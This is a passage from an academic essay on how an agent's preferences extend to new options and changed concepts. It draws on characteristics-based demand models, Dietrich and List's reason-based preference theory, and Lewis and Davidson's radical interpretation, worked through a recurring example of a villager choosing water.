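Ford had considered a similar vehicle in the early 1970s, but its managers worried that it would take sales from their station wagons. They were right that the two would compete, as station wagon sales fell from 950,000 in 1984 to 300,000 in 1991. Over the same period, the combined market share of minivans and station wagons stayed between about 10 and 13 per cent. The minivan was like the blue bus in this respect, since it mostly drew people who already wanted a family car.

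Petrin's figures, however, are retrospective. He used sales from 1981 to 1993, and his model has a separate weight for being a minivan, which nobody could have estimated before the first one was sold. Economists can also value a new product in retrospect without using characteristics. Nevo reports that Jerry Hausman valued Apple Cinnamon Cheerios at about $78 million a year by estimating the demand for each brand of cereal and the price at which nobody would buy the new one. To answer Lancaster's complaint, a model has to make predictions about a product before anyone has bought it.

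### Testing the model on milk

The methods so far assume particular formulas for utility. Blow and colleagues avoid this by asking whether *any* well-behaved utility function over the characteristics could have produced a household's purchases. They applied the test separately to each of 2,500 Danish households that recorded everything they bought in 1999 and 2000. The goods were six kinds of milk, organic and conventional, each at three levels of fat. The characteristics were fat, being organic, and "milkiness", meaning whatever all milk has in common.

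Suppose a household buys full-fat and skimmed milk in the same month, each in both organic and conventional form. According to the model, the household must pay the same premium for organic milk at both fat levels. If it pays 1.50 kroner extra for organic full-fat milk but only 1.00 extra for organic skimmed, no set of weights fits both premiums.

Blow and colleagues did not know the prices of the milks that a household had not bought. When they let these prices take any value, 94 per cent of households made purchases that fitted some utility function over the six milks, and 76 per cent made purchases that fitted one over the three characteristics. When they filled in the missing prices from other households' purchases, the figures fell to 71 and 60 per cent. Most households that passed the test for milks therefore also passed the stricter test for characteristics.

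For some households, the purchases also determine the weights. The average weights were 5.10 kroner for a litre of milkiness, 0.43 for each percentage point of fat and 0.99 for being organic, although nearly 17 per cent of the values for organic were negative. We could use such weights to predict the value of a milk with a different fat content. But the study tested whether the model fits purchases of existing milks, which is easier than predicting purchases of a new one.

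A model that fails the test can also be made to pass by adding unrecorded characteristics. Blow and colleagues prove that this is always possible if a household buys every good and its purchases fit some utility function over the goods. In the extreme case, each good has a characteristic of its own. Such a model fails only if the ordinary theory fails, but it predicts the value of new goods no better than that theory does.

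### Characteristics from text and images

Someone normally has to decide which characteristics to record. Hausman remarked that a model of this kind for French champagne would have to measure the bubbles. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, recall his objection and try to avoid it. They run product descriptions, reviews and pictures through trained neural networks, which turn each into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar numbers for similar texts or images. They then reduce these lists to a few dimensions, which they use as the characteristics.

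To test the method, they asked 9,265 people to choose one of ten books, then removed the chosen book and asked them to choose again. They fitted the models to the first choices only and used them to predict the second choices. Models using recorded attributes such as length and year of publication had 11.7 per cent less prediction error than a plain logit model, and models using embeddings of customer reviews had 23 per cent less.

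The plain model made the blue bus mistake. It predicted that people who could no longer choose the self-help book *Dopamine Detox* would most often switch to a popular mystery, but 60 per cent switched to one of the other two self-help books. The review model correctly ranked those two books as the most likely replacements, but predicted that only 44 per cent of people would switch to them. When one fantasy novel was removed, all the models predicted that a mystery would be the most likely replacement, but most readers switched to another fantasy book.

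A model can also learn characteristics directly from people's choices. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) does this with the viewing histories of two million Netflix users. Its main model can't value a new title, because a title that nobody has been able to watch has no learned characteristics. Lancaster's complaint therefore also applies to characteristics models if the characteristics come from past choices.

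Zielnicki and colleagues therefore built a second version from descriptions available before anyone watches a title, such as its cast, genre and labels added by staff. This version accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in titles' shares of viewing. It accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in how viewers substitute one title for another, compared with 73 per cent for the main model. These figures come from titles already on Netflix, so they are only indirect evidence about new ones.

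*From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a marketing system that also scores products absent from its training data. The system represents each product as a vector built from its recorded attributes and language-model embeddings of its description. It rescales every vector to the same length, so doubling all of a product's numbers before this step would leave its score unchanged. The score measures how well a product matches a customer, whereas in Lancaster's model more of every desirable characteristic is better.

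Embeddings reduce the researcher's discretion, but they can only use distinctions that leave a trace in the text or images. Suppose we made embeddings from everything people in Ana's village had written about water before they heard of microbes. Infected clear water would probably end up next to safe clear water, because nobody had described them differently.

### When the characteristic is new

The method fails for organic milk. Before it was on sale, no milk had the organic characteristic, so a household's choices between milks would have been the same whether it valued that characteristic at 2 kroner or at −2. More generally, old choices determine the value of a new good in a linear model only if its list of characteristics is a weighted combination of the old goods' lists. This is true of semi-skimmed milk but not of organic milk.

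Even then, the model leaves the household less to work out. Once it values organic skimmed milk, it can derive the values of organic semi-skimmed and organic full-fat milk from the old weight on fat. It needs only one new comparison for each new characteristic, whereas the cook needed one for every new dish.

Safety was not new in this sense for Ana, because the jars she had already chosen between differed in how likely they were to be safe. She lacked the concept, but the theorist could supply it. If all the water she had ever drunk had been safe, the theorist could not have inferred *b* from any number of villages.

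### What the weights describe

A realist may take Ana's *b* to measure a desire to stay well, which helps cause her choices in both villages. A constructivist can take it as part of a shorter summary that uses two numbers instead of a separate entry for every kind of jar.

The success of such models does not show that people value the characteristics themselves. In *Goods versus Characteristics*, Polisson (2011) compared models based on goods with models based on characteristics, using British purchases of milk. Because some models allow almost any behaviour, he took into account how many possible purchases each would rule out. The characteristics model did better on average, but only because it had fewer dimensions. Polisson suggests that other ways of simplifying the problem might have done as well, so the result gives little reason to think that shoppers have separate desires for fat and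 milkiness. Compiani and colleagues likewise treat the link between their embeddings and people's choices as a correlation, and advise against relying on it when a product's design changes.

Different lists of characteristics can also fit the same choices. The household with weights of 5.00 and 0.40 might want fat, or it might want creaminess, which rises with fat in every milk it has tried. The two descriptions predict the same choices until a dairy sells a low-fat milk thickened to taste creamy. The same problem arose with clear and safe water in Ana's first village, and it was resolved in the second only because the two characteristics occurred there in a different proportion.

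The realist can explain why the old weights should apply to a new product. If the weights measure lasting desires, those desires will still be there when the product arrives. The constructivist has to assume that the pattern in the old preferences will continue, which is often a reasonable prediction but does not follow from those preferences.

Valuing goods by their characteristics narrows the possible rankings much more than the rule of keeping old comparisons does. Once the two villages have fixed *a* and *b*, only one ranking of infected clear water and safe cloudy water remains. The procedure is also practical if someone has chosen the characteristics and the old options varied enough to separate them.

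The model is less useful for identifying errors. Suppose Ana's choices in the two villages gave *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, but she refuses clear water from an infected well as soon as a doctor explains microbes to her. The old weights imply that her refusal is a mistake. It is at least as likely that she always wanted to stay healthy and had not known that water could make her ill, in which case the weights are wrong.

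## Preferences based on reasons and their extension to new options

Another possible explanation for Ana's refusal of clear water from the infected well is that she was always disposed to value safety, but her choices began to depend on it only when the doctor brought it to mind. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) give a theory of preference change along these lines. Like Lancaster, they derive preferences between options from preferences between properties, but in their theory the properties that count can differ from one occasion to the next.

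### How properties determine preferences

The theory starts with a set of options and a set of properties that each option either has or lacks. On any occasion, some of the properties are "motivationally salient", which means that the agent forms its preferences by them. The set of salient properties, *M*, is the agent's motivational state. The agent also has a weighing relation, written ≥, which compares sets of properties and stays the same whatever *M* is. In state *M*, the agent weakly prefers *x* to *y* if and only if

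{properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}.

In Dietrich and List's example, an agent chooses between four cakes, which may or may not be sweet and may or may not be healthy. Its weighing relation puts {sweet, healthy} first, then {healthy}, then {sweet}, then the empty set. This one relation produces a different ranking in each motivational state:

| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
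|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
| Sweet only | The two sweet cakes tie for first, and the two plain cakes tie for last |
| Healthy only | The two healthy cakes tie for first, and the two unhealthy cakes tie for last |

If neither property is salient, the agent is indifferent between all four cakes.

Two axioms connect preferences in different states:

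- Axiom 1: if two options have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Axiom 2: if further properties become salient and neither of two options has any of them, the agent's preference between those two options stays the same.

The theorem also requires that whenever two sets of salient properties are possible motivational states, the set of properties they share is one too. Given this condition, an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive in every state satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates all its preferences.

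Without the condition, an agent can satisfy both axioms and still have preferences that no single weighing relation fits. Suppose its only possible states are {sweet, healthy} and {sweet, cheap}. In one state it prefers a cake that is merely sweet to a cake with none of the three properties, and in the other it has the opposite preference. Both preferences compare {sweet} with the empty set, so one weighing relation can't produce both. The agent breaks neither axiom, because neither state contains the other. If {sweet} is also a possible state, Axiom 2 requires both preferences to match the agent's preference in that state, so they can't conflict.

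The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose that two pairs of options, each in its own motivational state, present the same comparison between sets of properties. We remove from each state the properties that the other lacks. Neither option in a pair has any of the properties removed from its state, so by Axiom 2 the agent's preferences don't change. Both pairs are now in the same state, and corresponding options have the same salient properties, so Axiom 1 and transitivity ensure that the agent ranks the options in both pairs the same way.

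The agent's preferences determine the weighing relation only for sets of properties that the agent could compare within a single state. If sweetness and health were never salient together, the agent's preferences would not show how it weighs {sweet} against {healthy}.

### Changing preferences with fixed weights

If health replaces sweetness as the salient property, the agent switches from the sweet unhealthy cake to the plain healthy one, but its weighing relation stays the same. Dietrich and List describe someone who used to enjoy rich food but, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food based on whether it is healthy.

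Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, extend the idea to properties that come in degrees. They assume that preferences are continuous and that at least three dimensions can each produce a preference when salient alone. Similar axioms then imply that the agent ranks options by the sum of their values on the salient dimensions,

*u*(*x*) = Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), summing over the salient dimensions *j*.

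Suppose a large car scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, while a small car scores 5 and 7. A buyer who considers only convenience prefers the large car by 8 to 5. Once efficiency is also salient, the buyer prefers the small car by a total of 12 to 10. Dietrich and List think something like this happened when climate change became a political issue, since buyers already knew that large cars used a lot of petrol. They concede that energy costs were also rising, and only presume that some change in preferences would remain after accounting for petrol prices.

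Dietrich and List object to describing every such change as Bayesian learning. An economist might do this by replacing each option with a lottery over more detailed outcomes and saying that the agent's preferences between those outcomes never changed. They argue that a Bayesian learner must already have given some probability to every outcome it later takes into account, so it can't have been unaware of any of them. Bayesian learning also only rules possibilities out, which makes many changes of preference irreversible, whereas people can go back and forth. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient and reverse his preference against drinking.

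They also restate the theory in a form that seems suited to changes of ontology. The modeller describes the options objectively, but in each context the agent perceives an option only as a set of salient properties. Someone who perceives a caffè latte and a flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them, but may come to prefer one when she learns to tell them apart. In this "double-ontology" version, only the agent's perception changes, while its preferences between options *as perceived* stay fixed.

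This would solve Ana's problem if her fixed preferences already ranked everything she might come to perceive, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do. It derives the weighing relation from the agent's preferences in all possible motivational states, including states the agent has never been in. Someone who knows just the preferences Ana had before she heard of microbes can reconstruct only the part of the relation that those preferences reveal.

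### Predicting choices from old properties

A preference order lets us predict choices only among options it already ranks. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, claim that their theory can also make predictions about new options, because properties can be "recombined in new ways". In one of their examples, Bonnie always takes the largest fruit in the basket. If only size is salient for her, we can predict that she will take a big mango over a small apple, even if she has never seen a mango.

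Their 2016 model also gives properties to contexts, such as whether the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit. Contexts that share all these properties must make the same things salient. To predict a choice in a new context, we need to know what will be salient there and which option the agent prefers, given how the agent perceives the options. We can infer what will be salient if the new context matches an observed one in every respect that affects salience. Dietrich and List's three prediction rules ensure that we know the preference by requiring that the options, once reduced to their relevant properties, match a set the agent has already chosen from. They mention that one could instead require only that the agent's preferences between sets of properties rank one of the new options highest.

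Under the stricter rules, the mango can be new, but the agent must already have encountered the property sets {big} and {small}. We can predict how she ranks a new combination of salient properties only if something else determines its rank. One assumption that can determine it is separability, which Dietrich and List derive from a stronger version of Axiom 2. Under separability, adding the same property to two sets never changes which set ranks higher. For example, if someone prefers low-fat cherry yoghurt to full-fat cherry yoghurt, she also prefers low-fat vanilla to full-fat vanilla. Dietrich and List don't assume separability in general, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are present.

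A determinate prediction can still be wrong. Dietrich and List prove that their boldest rule predicts correctly if the explanation of the observed choices extends to the unobserved ones, with no new feature of the context affecting salience. But this condition is an assumption about the choices we want to predict. Dietrich and List think the assumption is more plausible when the observed contexts are numerous and representative. After Ana's ontology changes, the observed contexts are not representative, because none of her old choices involved water she perceived as infected.

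### What follows for Ana

Suppose that in Ana's old life all the clear water was safe and all the cloudy water was unsafe, and she always chose the clear water. The doctor now explains microbes to her and offers her a choice between clear water that contains them and cloudy water that he has boiled.

If only looks are salient, she sees the infected water as {clear} and the boiled water as having no relevant property, so she takes the infected water and is indifferent between it and safe clear water. If only safety is salient, she takes the boiled water and is indifferent between infected clear water and infected cloudy water. Both hypotheses fit all her old choices. If both properties are salient, her choice depends on how she weighs {clear} against {safe}, and no old choice required her to compare them.

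Perhaps "safe" became available to her only with the new ontology. If so, all her old preferences belong to the state in which only looks were salient, and the state in which safety is also salient is new. There are 24 strict rankings of the four kinds of water. Axiom 2 applies to the two infected kinds, since neither is safe, and requires her to keep preferring the clear one, which leaves 12 rankings. If her weighing relation is separable, she must also prefer clear water when both kinds are safe, and safety must count in the same direction for clear and cloudy water. Only 4 rankings remain, and in 2 of them safety makes water worse. In the other 2, safe clear water comes first and infected cloudy water last. These 2 differ only over whether boiled cloudy water ranks above infected clear water, which is the choice the doctor has offered her.

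So the axioms reduce the number of possible extensions, even for a property that Ana has only just conceived, but they can't determine the trade-off between the new property and the old one.

In the basic theory, an option has its actual properties, whatever the agent believes about it. If safety had been salient for Ana all along, the theory would imply that she avoided infected clear water before anyone had heard of microbes, even though she could not have recognised it. To describe her past correctly, we therefore have to add her beliefs. Dietrich and List (2011) do this by letting the agent rank lotteries. Ana saw a clear jar as a lottery that was certain to turn out safe.

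Once the model includes beliefs, there are two possible explanations for her refusal of the infected water. Either she always cared about safety and has learned which water is safe, or safety has become salient to her. Her later behaviour might help to distinguish them. If she still believes the doctor but goes back to drinking clear well water when people stop talking about microbes, a loss of salience explains the change and learning does not. If she never goes back, both explanations remain possible.

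### Schwarz's coffee cups

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, calls the theory "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", a standard tool of applied decision analysis that also evaluates options as combinations of attributes. Dietrich and List's theory differs in letting the context select the attributes. Schwarz likes multi-attribute theory and does not object to the core of the proposal, but he doubts that the added flexibility is always needed. For instance, an agent whose choices depend on the menu could simply care about a property that relates the option to the menu.

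One of Dietrich and List's results supports him. They prove that any choices explained by changes in which properties are salient can also be explained with the same properties salient in every context. Their character Coco takes a fruit at random unless the basket contains chocolate. The smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and he then takes the largest fruit. One explanation is that the chocolate makes size salient. Another is that size and the presence of chocolate are always salient for Coco, and he ranks big above small only when chocolate is present. Both explanations fit his choices, but they may lead to different predictions about baskets he has not yet seen.

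Schwarz's main objection is that the theory lacks an informative account of what makes a property selected. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. The theory could treat the colour of the cup as the only selected property and still predict the right preference, even though the colour is not a reason for it. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference, but then they could not explain reasons in terms of selected properties. It would also be unclear how selection relates to attention, which was supposed to explain why preferences shift between contexts.

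Dietrich and List deliberately leave salience undefined and treat it as a matter for psychology, which might connect it with attention, emotional response, understanding or simply awareness. In their 2016 paper, they list the kinds of evidence that could favour one explanation over another, including verbal reports, brain responses and the simplicity of the explanation. They also define a test based on choices, in which a property counts as salient if adding it to an option or removing it changes what the agent chooses. For example, if the drinker still takes the coffee when it is served in a blue cup and the tea in a red one, the colour of the cup was not her reason.

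This answers Schwarz where someone can run the experiment. The test is meant for agents that face a wide range of choices. If such an agent can choose between two sets of properties, it can also choose between versions of them with any of the options' own properties removed. If the drinker has only seen coffee in red cups, her past choices don't meet this condition. Ana's don't meet it either, because removing safety from clear water produces infected clear water, and we wanted to predict where she ranks that.

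| Supposed reason | Familiar choice | New choice |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of coffee | Coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue cup | Coffee in a blue cup over tea in a red cup |
| Red cup | Coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue cup | Tea in a red cup over coffee in a blue cup |
| Safety | Safe clear water over infected cloudy water | Safe cloudy water over infected clear water |
| Clear look | Safe clear water over infected cloudy water | Infected clear water over safe cloudy water |

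The cups example therefore raises a problem beyond the meaning of "selected". Taste and colour, like fat and creaminess in milk, fit the same choices as long as they vary together, so the agent's old preferences don't determine how to extend them to new options, even when we know that the agent chooses by properties.

Simplicity doesn't help here, since each explanation cites one property. The coffee drinker can tell us that she likes the taste, but Ana might have told us only that she liked clean water, which doesn't settle which explanation is right. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2013), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, proposes to remove the ambiguity by allowing only models constructed from the agent's choices in a fixed way. Such a rule would pick one explanation, but that wouldn't be evidence that the explanation is true. Dietrich and List warn that an explanation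 that fits old choices by coincidence is likely to fail in new contexts.

Schwarz also thinks the theory covers only one kind of reason. Your reason for carrying an umbrella may be that it is raining. But in a full description of the outcomes, the properties you prefer are being dry and warm. Rain belongs in the explanation because it makes your comfort depend on the umbrella. It should not be among the properties you weigh unless you care about rain for its own sake.

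Like the rain, the microbes in Ana's well matter to her, if she wants to stay healthy, because they make her health depend on which water she drinks. A modeller who gave "free of microbes" its own weight would treat a change in her beliefs as a change in her values, and might then predict that she would also refuse water containing harmless microbes. So a new ontology can add many properties to Ana's beliefs about the world without adding any to the things she wants.

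### Whether the reasons have to be real

Dietrich and List describe two readings of the weighing relation, one thin and one richer. Ranking {safe} above {clear} could mean only that the agent is disposed to prefer an option whose salient property is safety to one whose salient property is a clear look. It could also mean that the agent judges safety to be better and that this judgement underlies its preferences.

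Dietrich and List explain that the axioms also have two readings. If salience has its own psychological content, such as how a person imagines or perceives the options, experiments could show that the axioms are false. But we can also use the axioms to decide which properties to call salient. If Ana is not indifferent between two jars that share every property on our list, we conclude that the list is incomplete. Dietrich and List note that this second reading fits the spirit of classical decision theory, but they don't commit to either.

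A constructivist can therefore accept the whole theory as a summary of old preferences. But taste and cup colour then summarise the coffee drinker's choices equally well, and no further fact makes one of them the right basis for an extension. The constructivist can add safety to the list of salient properties after Ana takes the boiled water, or leave the list as it was if she takes the infected water. To predict her choice, we need to be able to find out what is salient before she chooses, and Dietrich and List can allow this because they are mentalists.

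The predictions require realism about reasons, which is weaker than realism about utility. The weighing relation only ranks sets of properties and involves no strengths of desire. Even the numbers in the 2011 theorem come from the agent's preferences under different sets of salient dimensions. Someone who thinks preferences are real judgements and utility merely summarises them can accept the theory, provided some of these judgements are about properties.

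Realism about reasons also affects how the theory does on the three tests. If Ana's salient properties and her weighing relation are real and we can discover them, they narrow her 24 possible rankings to one. Without that knowledge, the axioms leave 12, or 4 if we also assume separability.

To explain errors, Dietrich and List distinguish the properties an agent actually considers from those she ought to consider, and the way she weighs them from the acceptable ways of weighing them. If safety is a property Ana ought to consider, she makes a mistake when she drinks infected water for its looks. The rule of keeping old comparisons could not provide this account of error. But the standard has to come from a theory of prudence or morality, such as the view that only what affects the agent herself is relevant, because Ana's old preferences don't contain it.

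The procedure is simple once someone has listed the properties and found out which are salient. The list must exclude some properties. Dietrich and List show that if it includes properties such as "being this option in this context", the theory can explain any choices. It then gives no guidance about new ones. Limiting what can be salient restores some of the theory's content. For example, an agent with at most three salient properties can distinguish no more than 2³ = 8 levels of preference. Ana has an easier task than the modeller in one respect, because she can ask herself what she liked about clear water. If she had connected it with staying well, she can choose the boiled water on that basis. If she had never separated how water looks from what it does to her, she has no earlier answer to recall and has to decide now how much each matters.

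## Interpreting what an agent wants after its beliefs change

Ana may be unable to say whether she used to want water that looked clear or water that kept her well. Someone else could still ask which desire makes the best sense of everything she has done and would have done. Some philosophers think that Ana's desires are real, but that having a desire consists in its belonging to the best overall interpretation of the agent. They fall between the two readings of utility, agreeing with the realist that an agent's desires can go beyond its preference order, and with the constructivist that a desire is not a quantity one could identify apart from the rest of the agent's life.

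### What the interpreter starts from

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to know a man called Karl as a person. We begin with all the physical facts about him, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. We then have to work out what he believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis uses this imagined interpreter to ask how physical facts determine facts about the mind, not to offer a way to find out about real people. He assumes that two Karls physically alike in every respect, including their histories, could not differ in what they wanted.

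Six principles constrain the answer:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, with allowances for the life he has led.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his actions maximise expected utility.
- Truthfulness: he tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
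- Manifestation: the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

The principle of charity matters most when an agent's beliefs change. In the version Lewis prefers, we assume that Karl shares, at least roughly, our way of learning from evidence and our basic values. His beliefs differ from ours because he has had different evidence, and his desires differ because he has different beliefs. The match is only approximate, since his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel. This separates what someone values for its own sake from what she wants because of her beliefs, a distinction that Ana's preferences among jars did not reveal.

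### Starting from preferences between sentences

The philosopher Donald Davidson tried to work out what an agent believes, wants and means, all together. Psychologists who test decision theory describe options to a person and assume that she understands the descriptions as they do. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, drops this assumption. His interpreter knows which of two sentences an agent would rather have true, but not what either sentence means.

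Davidson applies Jeffrey's theory to uninterpreted sentences instead of propositions, so the interpreter must work out which words mean "not", "and" and "or". By Jeffrey's averaging formula, a sentence and its negation can't both be better, or both be worse, than a sentence bound to be true, such as "I swim or I do not". Davidson shows that if an unknown connective always fits a certain pattern based on this fact, and the agent is not indifferent to everything, the connective must mean "not both". The interpreter can define all the other connectives from it. For example, "not both *s* and *s*" means "not *s*".

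If we set the desirability of a sentence that is bound to be true at 0, the probability of any sentence about which the agent is not indifferent is

*P*(*s*) = 1 / (1 − *U*(*s*) / *U*(not *s*)).

For the swimmer described earlier, swimming had a desirability of 5 and not swimming −5, so the probability of a swim is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. The other numbers that fitted her preferences, 4 and −6.67, give a probability of 5/8. Davidson accepts this looseness because he expects the interpretation of language to be similarly loose.

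At this point the interpreter has a probability and a desirability for every sentence but can't yet say what any simple sentence is about, because preferences alone don't determine that. This would be true even if people's preferences were orderly enough for the representation theorems, which Meacham and Weisberg argued they are not. Savage's framework would leave even more undetermined, since it assigns probabilities only to states of the world and not, for instance, to the agent's choosing to drink from the stream tomorrow. Davidson also concedes that preferring one sentence true rather than another is itself a psychological attitude, so he has not reduced the mind to behaviour.

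He therefore also considers what causes the preferences. If an agent becomes confident of a sentence when the coffee is ready, and loses confidence when it is not, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready. But every belief has many causes. When someone sees a lion, the lion, the light and the nerve signals all help cause the resulting belief, but the belief is about the lion. Davidson suggests finding the right cause by adding a second observer, because the lion is the nearest cause that the two observers share.

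The nearest shared cause of what Ana and her neighbour say about water is the water in the jar. But the water they have talked about was both clear and safe, so we can't infer from this cause which *property* they mean by "clean". Davidson discusses a similar case, in which a learner points at a bull and says "That's a cow". She may be misapplying the concept of a cow, or correctly applying a concept that covers bulls too. We can't determine which from her use of that one sentence, but it helps to know when she would also say "That's an udder". Similarly, an interpreter could check whether Ana stops calling water "clean" when she hears that someone who drank it has fallen ill.

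### Later versions of the theory

Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that the 1974 paper has misled many readers about Lewis's theory, because the paper seems to make Karl's desires depend only on his own evidence and behaviour. In the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis called his statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". His considered view was that beliefs and desires are inner physical states, which get their contents from what typically causes them, and what they typically cause, in creatures of the same kind. On this view, Karl may want fame because he is in a state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people, even if his own behaviour never suggests it.

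Lewis called himself a "robust realist" about beliefs and desires. Elliott explains that Lewis compared their contents to the numbers on a temperature scale, which we assign to keep track of real states and their effects. Principles of fit connect contents to causes and effects. An assignment of probabilities and utilities fits if, after any evidence the agent might receive, the agent would maximise expected utility given the updated probabilities and the same basic utilities. Many strange assignments pass this test, so Lewis added principles of humanity. These count against assigning an agent a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, or contents built from unnatural properties, such as a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks.

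Williams (2020) gives the most developed current version in *The Metaphysics of Representation*. He first explains the contents of perceptions and intentions, using the notion of a function, and then turns to belief and desire. Pautz's summary of the second stage, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, is that the correct beliefs and desires are those that best rationalise the agent, given its perceptual evidence and dispositions to act. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, places Williams's account in the tradition of Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis. Elliott denies that Lewis needed a separate first stage, because on Lewis's account perceptions, beliefs, desires and intentions all get their contents together.

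In the interview *The Nature of Representation* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2015), Williams describes his long-standing interest in arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can also make sense of an agent's actions. He returns to such interpretations in *Reply to critics* with the example of Sally, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could make her action consistent with her attitudes by saying that she believes there is mud on the vine and wants some. But she has no evidence of mud and no reason to want any. For Williams, being rational includes responding well to evidence and reasons, so this interpretation makes Sally less rational than the ordinary one does.

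### Two interpretations of Ana

Ana's utilities were 1 for clear water, 0.7 for slightly cloudy water and 0 for foul water. One interpreter might say that she cares only about how water looks, and that 0.7 reflects how much she likes a slightly cloudy look. Another might say that she cares only about staying well, and that she is sure clear water is safe and foul water is not, and thinks slightly cloudy water has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. Both interpretations produce the same preferences among the old jars and gambles, but they differ in how Ana would respond to new evidence.

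| Jar | What Ana learns about it | Value if she wants a clear look | Value if she wants safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cloudy | Nothing new | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Slightly cloudy | The cloudiness is harmless chalk | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clear | Nothing new | 1 | 1 |
| Clear | It will make her ill | 1 | 0 |

Someone could have told Ana about the chalk before anyone mentioned microbes. This test is like swapping the cups in Schwarz's coffee example, except that it changes the agent's beliefs about an option rather than the option itself. How Ana would have responded matters even if nobody runs the test. Elliott gives the example of a man disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes. Even if he never meets a clown, that disposition is part of what makes it true that he fears them.

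However, fit alone can't rule out the first interpretation. If Ana refuses the clear water once she hears that it will make her ill, one could still claim that she cares only about how the water looks and expects it to turn foul before she drinks it. Charity rules this out, because nothing she has seen or heard supports that belief.

Charity about desires also supports the safety interpretation. In Ana's place, most of us would want to stay well and would value clear-looking water mainly because its clarity suggested that it was safe. Charity about beliefs is less decisive. Suppose Ana once drew infected water from the stream and called it "clean". She was right if she meant that it looked clear, but wrong if she meant that it was safe. An interpreter who tried to make as many of her beliefs true as possible would decide that she meant it looked clear. Lewis prefers a version of charity on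 which her mistake does not count against the safety interpretation, because we would have made the same mistake in her place.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects Davidson's principle of charity altogether. He argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which he thinks absurd. This is a better argument against assuming that people are mostly right than against assuming that they make understandable mistakes. Charity about desires has a different weakness, because it makes the interpreter's own values part of the evidence. Lewis replies that we could hardly do better by relying on an opinion we don't hold. That is reasonable when we interpret another human, but much less so when we interpret an agent whose basic values may be unlike ours.

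Simplicity helps little in interpreting Ana's desires until we know how she would respond to the evidence. Lewis applies the demand for simple rules to meanings, but we can extend it to desires. If she would refuse the infected water, a constant desire for safe water and a new belief explain this more simply than one desire replacing another. If she would go on drinking it, a constant desire for clear-looking water is the simpler explanation. In either case, simplicity counts against attributing to her a desire for water that looks clear until the doctor arrives and is safe afterwards.

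Naturalness also counts against that desire, but it hardly separates the two serious candidates. Looking clear is a fairly uniform optical property, whereas safe water is free of a long list of germs and poisons with little in common except that they harm people. This may slightly favour the clear look, although "keeps people well" is not an odd or artificial property. Elliott points out that naturalness was only one of several factors for Lewis, and doubts that it is essential to Lewis's view.

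Causal history supports different interpretations depending on which causes we consider. The look of a jar makes Ana reach for it, but she may care about clean water because foul water made her ill as a child. Davidson gives causes outside the agent a direct role in determining what its attitudes are about. Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* describes Lewis's strategy as internalist, so on that approach Ana's childhood matters mainly through the evidence it gave her and the state it left her in.

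### Newtonian mass and partly determinate desires

Ana's dispositions might not favour either interpretation. Perhaps news about chalk would have made her value cloudy water more on some days but not on others. *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), by the philosopher Hartry Field, describes a comparable case in physics. Relativity theory distinguishes a body's rest mass, which does not depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass. At ordinary speeds the two are almost equal, so Newton's followers had no reason to distinguish them.

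Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two they were referring to. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his view, the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true whichever quantity we assign to it, false if it is false on both assignments, and otherwise neither. Ana's desire for clean water could be a partial desire for a clear look and a partial desire for safety:

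| Would this water have given Ana what she wanted? | If she wanted a clear look | If she wanted safety | If her desire was partly for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe clear water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boiled cloudy water | No | Yes | No definite answer |
| Infected clear water | Yes | No | No definite answer |
| Infected cloudy water | No | No | No |

Ana's old beliefs also resemble Newtonian beliefs about mass. Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. No single quantity makes both claims true. Ana believed that she could tell by looking whether water was clean and that clean water would keep her well, but no property of water in her new ontology fits both beliefs. So her old desire can be indeterminate even if she was certain what she wanted.

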